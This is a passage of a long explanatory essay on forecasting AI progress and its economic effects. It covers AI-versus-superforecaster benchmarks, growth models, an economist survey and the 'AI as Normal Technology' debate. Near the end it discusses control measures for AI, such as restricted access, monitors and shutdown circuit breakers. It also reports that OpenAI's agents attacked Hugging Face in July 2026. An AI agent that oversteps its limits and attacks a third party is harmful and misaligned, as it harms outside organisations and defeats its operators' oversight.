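People may underestimate how quickly AI will improve on tests and overestimate how quickly it will change the world. The forecasts about radiologists and robotaxis fit this pattern. So do the tournament's climate questions, on which the same participants who underestimated AI test scores expected cheaper hydrogen and more carbon dioxide removal than occurred. Those outcomes depend on building and running plants, which is slower than training a new model. But hydrogen plants are very different from software, so the comparison can't show how quickly offices will adopt AI.

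Simon's forecast was wrong about capability rather than adoption, since employers in 1985 had no machines that could do every job. *AI 2027* has also fallen short mainly on capability. The Metaculus question falls somewhere between the two, because a company might have had the necessary technology for some time without running the tests.

Most of the forecasts that were too slow are averages or medians from panels and surveys, while most of those that were too fast come from individuals with strong views, some of whom were selling the technology. Perhaps panels are too cautious and enthusiasts too bold, whether they are forecasting test results or real-world effects. To tell whether the errors come from the type of forecaster or from what was being forecast, we would need the same people to forecast both tests and effects.

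These cases are not a random sample either. People remember Simon and Hinton because they were famous and wrong. A search would also find many equally confident but mistaken predictions that AI would never write a decent poem or win at Go. The tournament results are the most trustworthy because the organisers wrote down their questions before anyone knew the answers.

There is good evidence that panels of experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests between 2021 and 2026. The evidence that forecasters overestimated AI's effects is much weaker, because so few scored questions have covered those effects. LEAP's questions about work hours, drug sales and robotaxi rides should provide better evidence as they resolve, mostly in 2030. Adding several years to any predicted economic effect because of the radiologist example means relying more on one anecdote than on a pattern.

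### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. If they became better forecasters than any person, they could answer thousands of questions a day and predict AI's future without relying on people who may be tired or self-interested.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI systems forecast, using a continually renewed set of questions. About half the types of question come from databases, such as whether a share price or an interest rate will rise. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Nobody knows the answers when the systems submit their forecasts, so the systems can't recall them from training.

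In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often require judgement about a single unusual event. AI had already matched the superforecasters on the database questions in May.

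"Parity" here means that the organisers couldn't rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce at least as large a difference in the tested direction 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead.

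The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024 and the AI systems answer newer questions. The institute adjusts the scores for estimated differences in difficulty between the questions. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and has promised a new round with superforecasters in the autumn of 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although their usual method depends on discussion and updating. It also complains that some market questions, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from a sports database and have little to do with what governments need to know. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical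 report on an AI forecasting system, makes a similar complaint about questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings.

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute had found that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that repeats the market's price will score about as well as the market without any judgement of its own. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system did no worse than the market at predicting US interest-rate decisions but relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the same decisions. In September 2025, they were certain of a cut while the market put the chance at a little over 90%. That is a tiny advantage on one decision, because a forecast of 92% has a Brier score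 of only 0.0064 when the event happens, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100%.

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids several of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions at about the same time. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hides from the bots. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't join the team just by being lucky on the questions used in the comparison.

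The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. A negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
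| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving a 50% chance to something that happens and the professionals giving it 61%. For a score of −0.26, the professionals' figure would be 50.13%. The p-value for the summer was 0.935, so if the teams were equally skilled, luck would usually produce a larger gap. Four of the ten professionals still ranked individually above every bot, although Metaculus had found nine of the ten doing so in the spring.

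Despite this near tie, the professionals may still be slightly ahead. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. At the lower end, the professionals would give about 52.5% to something the bots gave 50%. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' wide margin in every earlier Metaculus contest as evidence that the best humans were still ahead. That argument is weaker now that the large lead of 2025 has gone.

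AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest among hundreds of people and bots that ended in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His win is weaker evidence that AI can beat the best human forecasters, because they don't necessarily enter and luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of those startups, compares such results to exhibition matches.

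Together, the results make it likely that the best AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Near-equality doesn't prove these forecasts wrong, because they were about when AI would beat the baseline. But both may turn out to be too slow, like others before them.

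### From months to decades

Skill at short-run questions carries over to slightly longer ones. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But even superforecasters were less accurate further ahead, and 300 days is a small fraction of the time until 2050.

Some errors also have little effect on short-run scores but a large effect on long-run forecasts. Suppose a certain kind of upheaval has a 5% chance each year, and one forecaster correctly says 5% while another says 2%. On one-year questions, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by only 0.03², or 0.0009, and it would take roughly 850 independent questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Over 25 years, however, the correct annual figure implies a 72% chance of at least one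 upheaval, while the mistaken one implies 40%.

The assumption that things will mostly stay the same is useful for short-run questions, such as next month's petrol price, which is why the no-change rule did so well in the 2022 tournament. Predicting whether AI will bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution means judging whether that assumption will fail, and a forecaster can have an excellent record without ever having faced such a question. *AIA Forecaster* adds that skill in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to another.

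AI systems that make forecasts may make the same errors about AI that people have made. Astral Codex Ten reports that they too have underestimated its progress. When researchers told a system to assume the views of people who expect very rapid progress, it raised all its AI forecasts without working out what those views implied. Tests about a year earlier had also found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a given party won an election. Forecasts about AI's effects are often conditional, because they depend on how capable AI becomes.

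Long-range forecasts are harder to test for AI systems than for people, whose forecasts from decades ago can be checked against what happened. A developer can give a system old information and ask it about later events, but the system's training data may already include the outcomes. A fair test of 25-year forecasts would need a capable model trained without any information about the past 25 years. The next questions from the 2022 tournament close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

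## What economists' models and forecasts say about growth

Economists can work out what would have to happen for AI to raise growth by a given amount. Their results range from estimates that AI will add less than 1% to output over ten years to scenarios in which output grows by 30% a year, which would make an economy nearly 14 times as large in the same time. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about how much of today's work AI will take over and how far the work it can't do will hold back the rest.

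### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. If a family spends 5% of its income on electricity and the price falls by 20%, the family is about 1% better off. Similarly, the gain in the whole economy's total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects times the average saving on those tasks.

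Acemoglu starts from research suggesting that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. He expects AI to be worth the expense within ten years for less than a quarter of these, or about 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with call-centre staff and writers suggest that AI cuts labour costs by an average of 27%. Since labour makes up a little over half the cost of a task, this cuts the total cost by about 15%. The productivity gain over ten years is then 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7%, which is 0.07 percentage points a year.

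A critic can change either input. The table assumes that labour is 57% of costs.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Saving on total cost | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Same tasks, but AI does all the labour for nothing | 4.6% | 57% | 2.6% |
| AI helps with every task it could affect | 19.9% | 15% | 3.1% |
| AI does all the labour in every task it could affect | 19.9% | 57% | 11.3% |

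Even in the last row, AI adds only about one percentage point a year. That would double recent US productivity growth, but it is far below 30%. To get a much larger estimate from this formula, a critic has to argue that AI will affect far more than a fifth of tasks, as anyone who expects HLMI soon would.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a larger gain, mainly because it assumes a larger saving. It reports experiments in which AI helped with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and productivity rose about three times as much as Acemoglu assumed. Its estimate for the economy applies a projected productivity gain of 175% to all 19.9% of tasks, with labour again at 57% of costs. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 20% over ten years. But this treats a 175% rise in productivity as a 175% saving, which is impossible because a saving can't exceed the whole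 cost. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done needs 36% of the time for the same work, so the saving is 64%. Using that number reduces the gain for the economy to about 7%. The 20% figure would be right only if customers wanted nearly three times as much consulting and analysis at today's prices.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also questioned Acemoglu's inputs. They used similar reasoning but different numbers for what AI can do and where using it will be profitable. Their estimate, as reported in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), is about 0.7 percentage points a year, which is ten times Acemoglu's.

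All these estimates count each saving once. If AI makes bookkeeping cheaper, output rises to a higher level and growth then returns to its old rate. AI could raise growth permanently only by improving the economy again and again, for example by doing research.

### How growth could feed on itself

The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that companies can build more machines but not more workers. Suppose an economy produces $100 a year with machines worth $250. It invests $20 of its output in new machines while $12.50 worth of old ones wear out, so its stock of machines grows by $7.50, or 3%. Jones and Tonetti use roughly these proportions. Today, 3% more machines would raise output by only a little over 1%, because there would be no extra workers to use them.

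If AI and robots did all the work, 3% more machines would produce 3% more output. The economy could then grow by 3% a year by adding 3% more machines each year, even if nobody invented anything.

Inventions would then have a much larger effect than they do now. If they doubled what each machine produces, the same $250 of machines would make $200 a year, and investment would rise from $20 to $40. After allowing for $12.50 of wear, the stock of machines would grow by 11% a year. A second doubling would raise the growth rate to 27%, close to the 30% that Tom Davidson discussed in a 2021 report on explosive growth.

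Automated research could sustain the flow of inventions even as ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. But in the version of their model fitted to US private business, that doubling also makes machines about 17 times as productive at the tasks they do. If machines do everything, output rises at least that much, so a fixed share of it pays for more than the eightfold increase in research, and discoveries come faster and faster. If people still do essential work, output rises much less, and research budgets may not keep up.

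Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises their review as showing that growth could keep accelerating if AI automates both production and research. In some of these models, output becomes infinite by a definite date. No real economy could do that, so the models must stop being accurate before then, when something they leave out, such as energy or land, runs short. We can't tell from the models whether that happens at 5% growth or at 50%.

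Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed the arguments in 2024 and put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They listed reasons why growth might not explode even with such AI, including regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want.

Explosive growth might not make most people rich. In a model that Korinek published in 2024, productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI. But because machines can then do any job, employers don't have to pay a person more than a machine costs, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

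### Weak links

In 2019, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied AI with a similar model and emphasised what could hold growth back. If production requires many different tasks, those that AI can't do may limit output however good it becomes at the others. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

Consider a clinic with two tasks, diagnosis and nursing, each of which accounts for half its costs. Patients need both, and extra diagnosis is a poor replacement for nursing. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if replacement is impossible and rises as it gets easier. If the elasticity is 0.5, the number of patients the clinic can treat, compared with today, is

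1 / (0.5/d + 0.5/n)

where d and n are the amounts of diagnosis and nursing compared with today. With twice as much diagnosis and the same nursing, the clinic treats 1.33 times as many patients. With ten times as much diagnosis it treats 1.82 times as many, and with a hundred times as much, 1.98. Even if diagnosis becomes free and unlimited, it can treat only twice as many patients as before.

Jones and Tonetti give a general formula. If tasks that make up a share s of costs become free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of (1 / (1 − s)) raised to the power σ / (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity (below 1). The table applies this to a case where AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at roughly a third of the economy, and a case where it takes over 95% of everything.

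| Elasticity of substitution | One-third of costs become free | 95% of costs become free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | Output × 1.19 | Output × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 20 |
| 0.75 | × 3.4 | × 8,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free office work would make the economy less than a fifth larger. After that one-time gain, growth would depend on how fast people improve at the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti put that rate of improvement at only 0.5% a year.

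The table also shows that the gain in output depends heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to measure, especially for tasks that nobody has yet automated. If it is 0.75 rather than 0.3, free office work more than triples output.

The formula also holds the amount of other work fixed, so it leaves out what happens to the people AI replaces. Suppose the clinic's diagnosticians could all become equally good nurses. Nursing would double, and the clinic could treat four times as many patients as before, instead of twice as many. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same reasoning raises the gain from free office work from 19% to about 79%. A 55-year-old accountant may not want to become an electrician, or be able to, so the true effect probably lies between the two figures. The gain is still limited, but over a few decades the freed workers might contribute more to it than AI does directly.

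Someone who expects AI to do everything can accept the argument about weak links and still expect explosive growth. HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, covers every task, so it would leave no weak links in production. Aghion and his co-authors noted that growth could explode if AI fully automated both goods and research. The disagreement is therefore about the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be doing some of these for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or playing professional sport. A better robot could rewire the building, but spectators may always want to watch people play, however well machines do it, and tasks reserved for people in this way would remain a limit even if AI could do them.

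### When growth would speed up

Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to estimate how quickly growth might change. By their measure, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculate that if machines had improved just as much but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Better machines help most when they also take over more of the slow human tasks.

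Jones and Tonetti then project this process forward, with growth funding research and research leading to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of US private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. They run the projection with different assumptions about whether machines eventually do every task. In one version growth finally explodes and in another it becomes very slow, but the paths look the same for the next 75 years. Ordinary growth in the 2030s would therefore be very weak evidence about which future to expect.

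Jones and Tonetti's second projection assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. Actual US growth averaged about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, so the economy is not on this path so far. Jones and Tonetti regard the projection as an extreme case, and stress that even in this case growth takes decades to explode.

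Both projections rely on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines took over by asking ChatGPT to research the question, which they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Such an error would invalidate the projected dates but not the general argument about weak links.

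*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also applies the weak-link argument to harm. The large benefits come late because nearly every weak link must be removed before growth accelerates, but a criminal needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at programming but useless at nursing might add little to output and still let someone attack the banking system.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

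A model shows what follows from its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti can show that growth won't explode if there is an essential task that only people can do, but they can't show that such a task will always exist. Economists need judgement to choose between assumptions and to allow for things that growth models usually leave out, such as trade wars or a backlash against AI. A survey of economists collects that judgement, though respondents don't have to base their forecasts on a consistent model.

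Karger and colleagues carried out such a survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions, which allowed far more thought than the 15-minute survey of AI researchers. Experts received $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 contacted (3%) finished, and some of those didn't meet the criteria. Only two of the economists came from the list of especially well-known ones. Weighting the economists by experience and continent made little difference to the main results, but, as with LEAP, that doesn't rule out non-response bias.

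The survey used LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, which describe what AI can do in 2030, not how widely people use it. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate 47% and the rapid 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

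Respondents then forecast the US economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress. The table shows each group's median forecast. Growth is the annual average for 2045 to 2049. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid AI | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, rapid AI |
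|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists think there is a 61% chance of at least moderate AI progress but expect growth close to today's, because they expect faster progress to add little to growth. For the years up to 2030, their median forecasts were 2.0% growth with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. That is still higher than most official and private forecasts for the same years, which are around 2%.

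The effect on jobs would be easier to notice. With slow AI progress, the economists expect labour force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050, mainly because the population is ageing. With rapid progress, they expect it to be another 4.2 percentage points lower, a difference of around 10 million people. Yet they expect unemployment of only 6% in that case. People who retire early or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so most of the change could be missing from the unemployment rate.

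### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who expect very different growth mostly disagree about how capable AI will become, and would expect roughly the same economy if they assumed the same capabilities. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) instead attributes the disagreement to economists taking weak links much more seriously than AI researchers do. Better evidence about AI's progress would settle most of the argument if Cunningham is right, but if he is wrong, people could still disagree about growth even after AI passed every test.

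Two examples show how researchers can use a survey to tell these explanations apart. In the first, two economists agree that growth will be 8% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Their average forecasts are 4.4% and 2.6%, and they differ only because the economists disagree about AI progress. In the second, both economists give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 8% growth with it and the other 3%. Their average forecasts are 3.5% and 2.25%, and the gap comes entirely from their views about how the economy would respond.

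Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. More than four-fifths of it came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen for 0.3%. So about 98% of the disagreement between economists was about how much growth a given scenario would bring. The results for 2050 and for the AI experts were similar.

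LEAP's results support this. In February 2026 its economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, twice the median in the survey by Karger and colleagues, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, making it 10 percentage points more likely raises the forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The 98% still overstates the case against Cunningham. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so they don't cover disagreement about how much further it will advance by 2050. If one economist thinks AI will stall after 2030 and another expects superintelligence by 2040, they may choose the same scenario but give very different growth forecasts for 2050. The calculation would count that as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different abilities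 within one scenario, such as AI that is brilliant at research but clumsy at controlling robots. When they combined the forecasts, they capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. The cap is reasonable for describing the typical economist, but it removes most of the difference between 10% growth and the explosive growth that Cunningham was trying to explain.

The survey is therefore good evidence that economists disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy over the next few years, but much weaker evidence about why their views of 2050 differ from those of people who expect explosive growth.

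### Explosive growth and the rapid scenario

No group's median forecast came close to explosive growth. With rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast was 3.5% a year, below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. But a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of at least 10% for the same scenario, which is far outside modern American experience.

The economists' forecasts differ from the models of explosive growth partly because they assume different levels of AI capability. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, but explosive growth may require AI that can do all of them. Someone who thinks the remaining tasks would be weak links that hold back output could expect no explosive growth even with astonishingly capable AI.

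But weak links alone don't explain a forecast as low as 3.5%. Jones and Tonetti's formula, with their low elasticity of 0.3, gives a 3.6-fold rise in output if machines can do unlimited amounts of 95% of the work. Spread over 25 years, that would add about five percentage points to annual growth. The economists expect rapid AI progress to add about one point, which would make the US economy roughly 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. That gain is much closer to the 19% from automating office work alone than to a 3.6-fold rise, even though the rapid-progress scenario includes robots that can work in any factory.

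The economists also seem to expect people to go on doing a large part of the work for decades after AI can do most of it. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects workers to receive 45% of output in 2050, down from about 55% in 2025. If machines did nearly all the work and people were no longer essential to it, almost all income would go to the owners of the machines.

One possible reason, which Karger and colleagues suggest, is that the economists relied too much on the chart of historical growth that the survey showed next to each question. The economists themselves most often cited the time that companies take to adopt a new technology, along with shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict. Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect only 3.3% growth in the years up to 2030, when AI with these abilities would be new. It is less convincing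 for the late 2040s, when companies would have had almost twenty years to adopt it, unless AI spreads as slowly as electricity did.

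## The argument that AI is a normal technology

Two Princeton University computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan, made the best-known case for expecting AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they predicted that its large economic and social effects would take decades to unfold. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is something like a new species that will slip out of human control or transform society whatever people decide.

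Calling AI a normal technology combines a description, a prediction and a prescription: AI is a tool today, it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and people should treat it as a tool they can and should control. Someone could accept the description but reject the prediction, for example by expecting AI to be more than a tool by 2035.

The view that AI is a normal technology still allows for very large changes. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with their main opponents, Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical work. A change that large would arguably reach level 9 on the Technological Richter Scale and count as transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. So their dispute with people who expect superintelligence is mostly about speed and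 control.

"AI as Normal Technology" presents its forecast as the median outcome but gives no probabilities, so it is hard to compare with the forecasts of a panel such as LEAP. It does predict that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. That is consistent with the AI researchers' survey date of 2098 for machines that can do every occupation, but not with the same survey's date of 2042 for machines that can do every task.

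### From a new model to a changed workplace

Kapoor and Narayanan divide AI's progress into four stages that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations, habits and laws change to make good use of them. In a World Bank presentation, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of the first stage, an AI code editor of the second, individuals making simple apps with AI of the third, and extreme personalisation of the fourth. A breakthrough in methods can happen overnight without speeding up the later stages.

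Turning a method into a product takes a long time where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected more data that helped improve the next ones. This took over two decades, because developers could not safely let thousands of unreliable cars learn by crashing. Kapoor and Narayanan expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from real customers or patients. AI also cannot read much of an organisation's knowledge, because it is in employees' heads and not in documents.

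"AI as Normal Technology" argues that benchmarks measure progress in AI methods much better than they measure usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the US bar exam, which mainly tests legal knowledge that a language model can retrieve. But a lawyer preparing a court filing has to choose a strategy, and there is no answer key for that. The work whose automation would change the profession most is therefore the hardest to test. The paper criticises forecasting platforms for the same reason. Metaculus users gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defines parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

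Kapoor and Narayanan find that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where a mistake can ruin someone's life. They had collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit another crime, and most used simple statistical formulas. Complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic, a health-software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, partly because one of its clues was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That clue was useless for patients no doctor had yet diagnosed, and in hospitals the tool missed two-thirds of cases.

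This argument doesn't imply that AI will stop improving, and it is separate from LeCun's argument that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many disappointed users took a new interest in the essay. Kapoor and Narayanan found this strange, as they wrote that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in a guide to their views. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them.

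### Electric factories

Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the economist Paul David's history of electrification to argue that the longest delays come from reorganising work. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years.

Factory owners had good reason to hesitate before switching from steam to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so each machine had to stand where the shafts ran. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came when owners laid out the whole factory around the production line, which required new buildings, new management methods, more autonomy for employees, and different hiring and training. Nobody knew in advance which arrangements would work, so firms in many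 industries had to experiment.

An office could easily repeat this history. Suppose a firm's lawyers take a day to draft a contract, and then three managers each keep it for a week. If AI does the drafting in a minute, the contract takes 21 days instead of 22. To save more time, the firm has to decide which contracts no longer need three signatures. That decision involves trust, liability and the managers' jobs, and a better drafting model won't settle it.

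Some institutions don't reorganise even when everyone can see the problems this causes. The guide in AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

### People as supervisors

Kapoor and Narayanan expect that as AI takes over tasks, people will spend more of their time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Before the industrial revolution most jobs were manual labour, whereas factory workers today mainly monitor, program and repair machines. A task also becomes cheap when machines take it over, and people turn to work that machines can't yet do. So even if AI one day does everything people do now, human labour may still have value.

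They also deny that people must match an AI's intelligence to control it. They argue that control depends on limiting the AI's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and that a company can do this however capable the AI is. The company can give the AI access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, use simpler systems to monitor it, and install circuit breakers that shut it down when it crosses a limit. Requiring a person to approve every action would either waste the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve actions without checking them. They say in the guide in AI as Normal Technology that this kind of control doesn't seem particularly hard to achieve.

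That has looked too confident since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The precautions that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend might have prevented the attack, but one of the world's richest AI companies didn't apply them well enough. They had also predicted that market forces would encourage companies to control AI well, because error-prone AI makes little business sense. This works best when errors harm the company that runs the AI, but OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face.

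### Whether AI will spread like earlier technologies

The obstacles Kapoor and Narayanan list imply that AI's effects will take decades only if AI spreads at roughly the speed of earlier technologies, human institutions set that speed, and AI can't get round those institutions by doing the adopting, or the research, itself. Each of these assumptions has drawn serious objections.

AI's gains may arrive sooner than electricity's did. A factory owner in 1900 often had to wait for a power supply and then for a new building, while AI reaches offices through computers they already have. Suppose that 15 of electricity's 40 years of delay went on power stations and wiring, and 25 on learning to reorganise. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, AI's gains would appear around 2062 if the full 40 years applied, but around 2047 if only the 25 years of learning did. Nobody knows the true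 split, so the history of electricity is better evidence that delays occur than of how long AI's will last.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people now get access to new technology much faster. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer, whereas a new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of users in a day. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that this makes adoption feel like a tsunami, because everyone constantly has to decide whether to use the latest feature. But they think faster access has sped up adoption as a whole only slightly, since people still have to change how they work.

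In 2025 the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, answered the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written mainly by the doctor and blogger Scott Alexander. It argues that AI spreads differently because it is so general and can work like a human assistant. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what might be missing. Alexander does this himself, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He regards the 50 prediction tools as a relic of the 2010s, when few people could imagine any other use for AI in such fields.

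Kapoor and Narayanan reply in AI as Normal Technology that such figures lump together very different uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Part of the gap between 12% and 76% must come from differences between the questions, since "clinical decisions" can include checking a dose. Alexander's evidence still shows that individuals adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. But it doesn't show that hospitals have reorganised around AI, and reorganisation was the slow part of electrification.

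Slow adoption wouldn't make AI normal in every sense, either. Farming took thousands of years to spread, yet it ranks at level 9 on the Technological Richter Scale. If AI spread slowly, that would therefore be evidence about when its effects will come, not about how large they will eventually be. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay by the blogger oliviahelens, calls for urgent work on AI governance and safety because AI may turn out to be very different from normal technology. The essay also suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan's view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that has no bearing on whether it is. On the forum LessWrong, oliviahelens acknowledged that the essay overlaps heavily with Alexander's reply, though it adds a further year's evidence and a few new points.

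### Cautious institutions and aggressive adopters

Alexander disputes the idea that institutions set the pace, mainly because he thinks Kapoor and Narayanan look at the most cautious users. He expects the most aggressive users to determine how fast AI spreads. Computers changed the world even though some government archives still work on paper.

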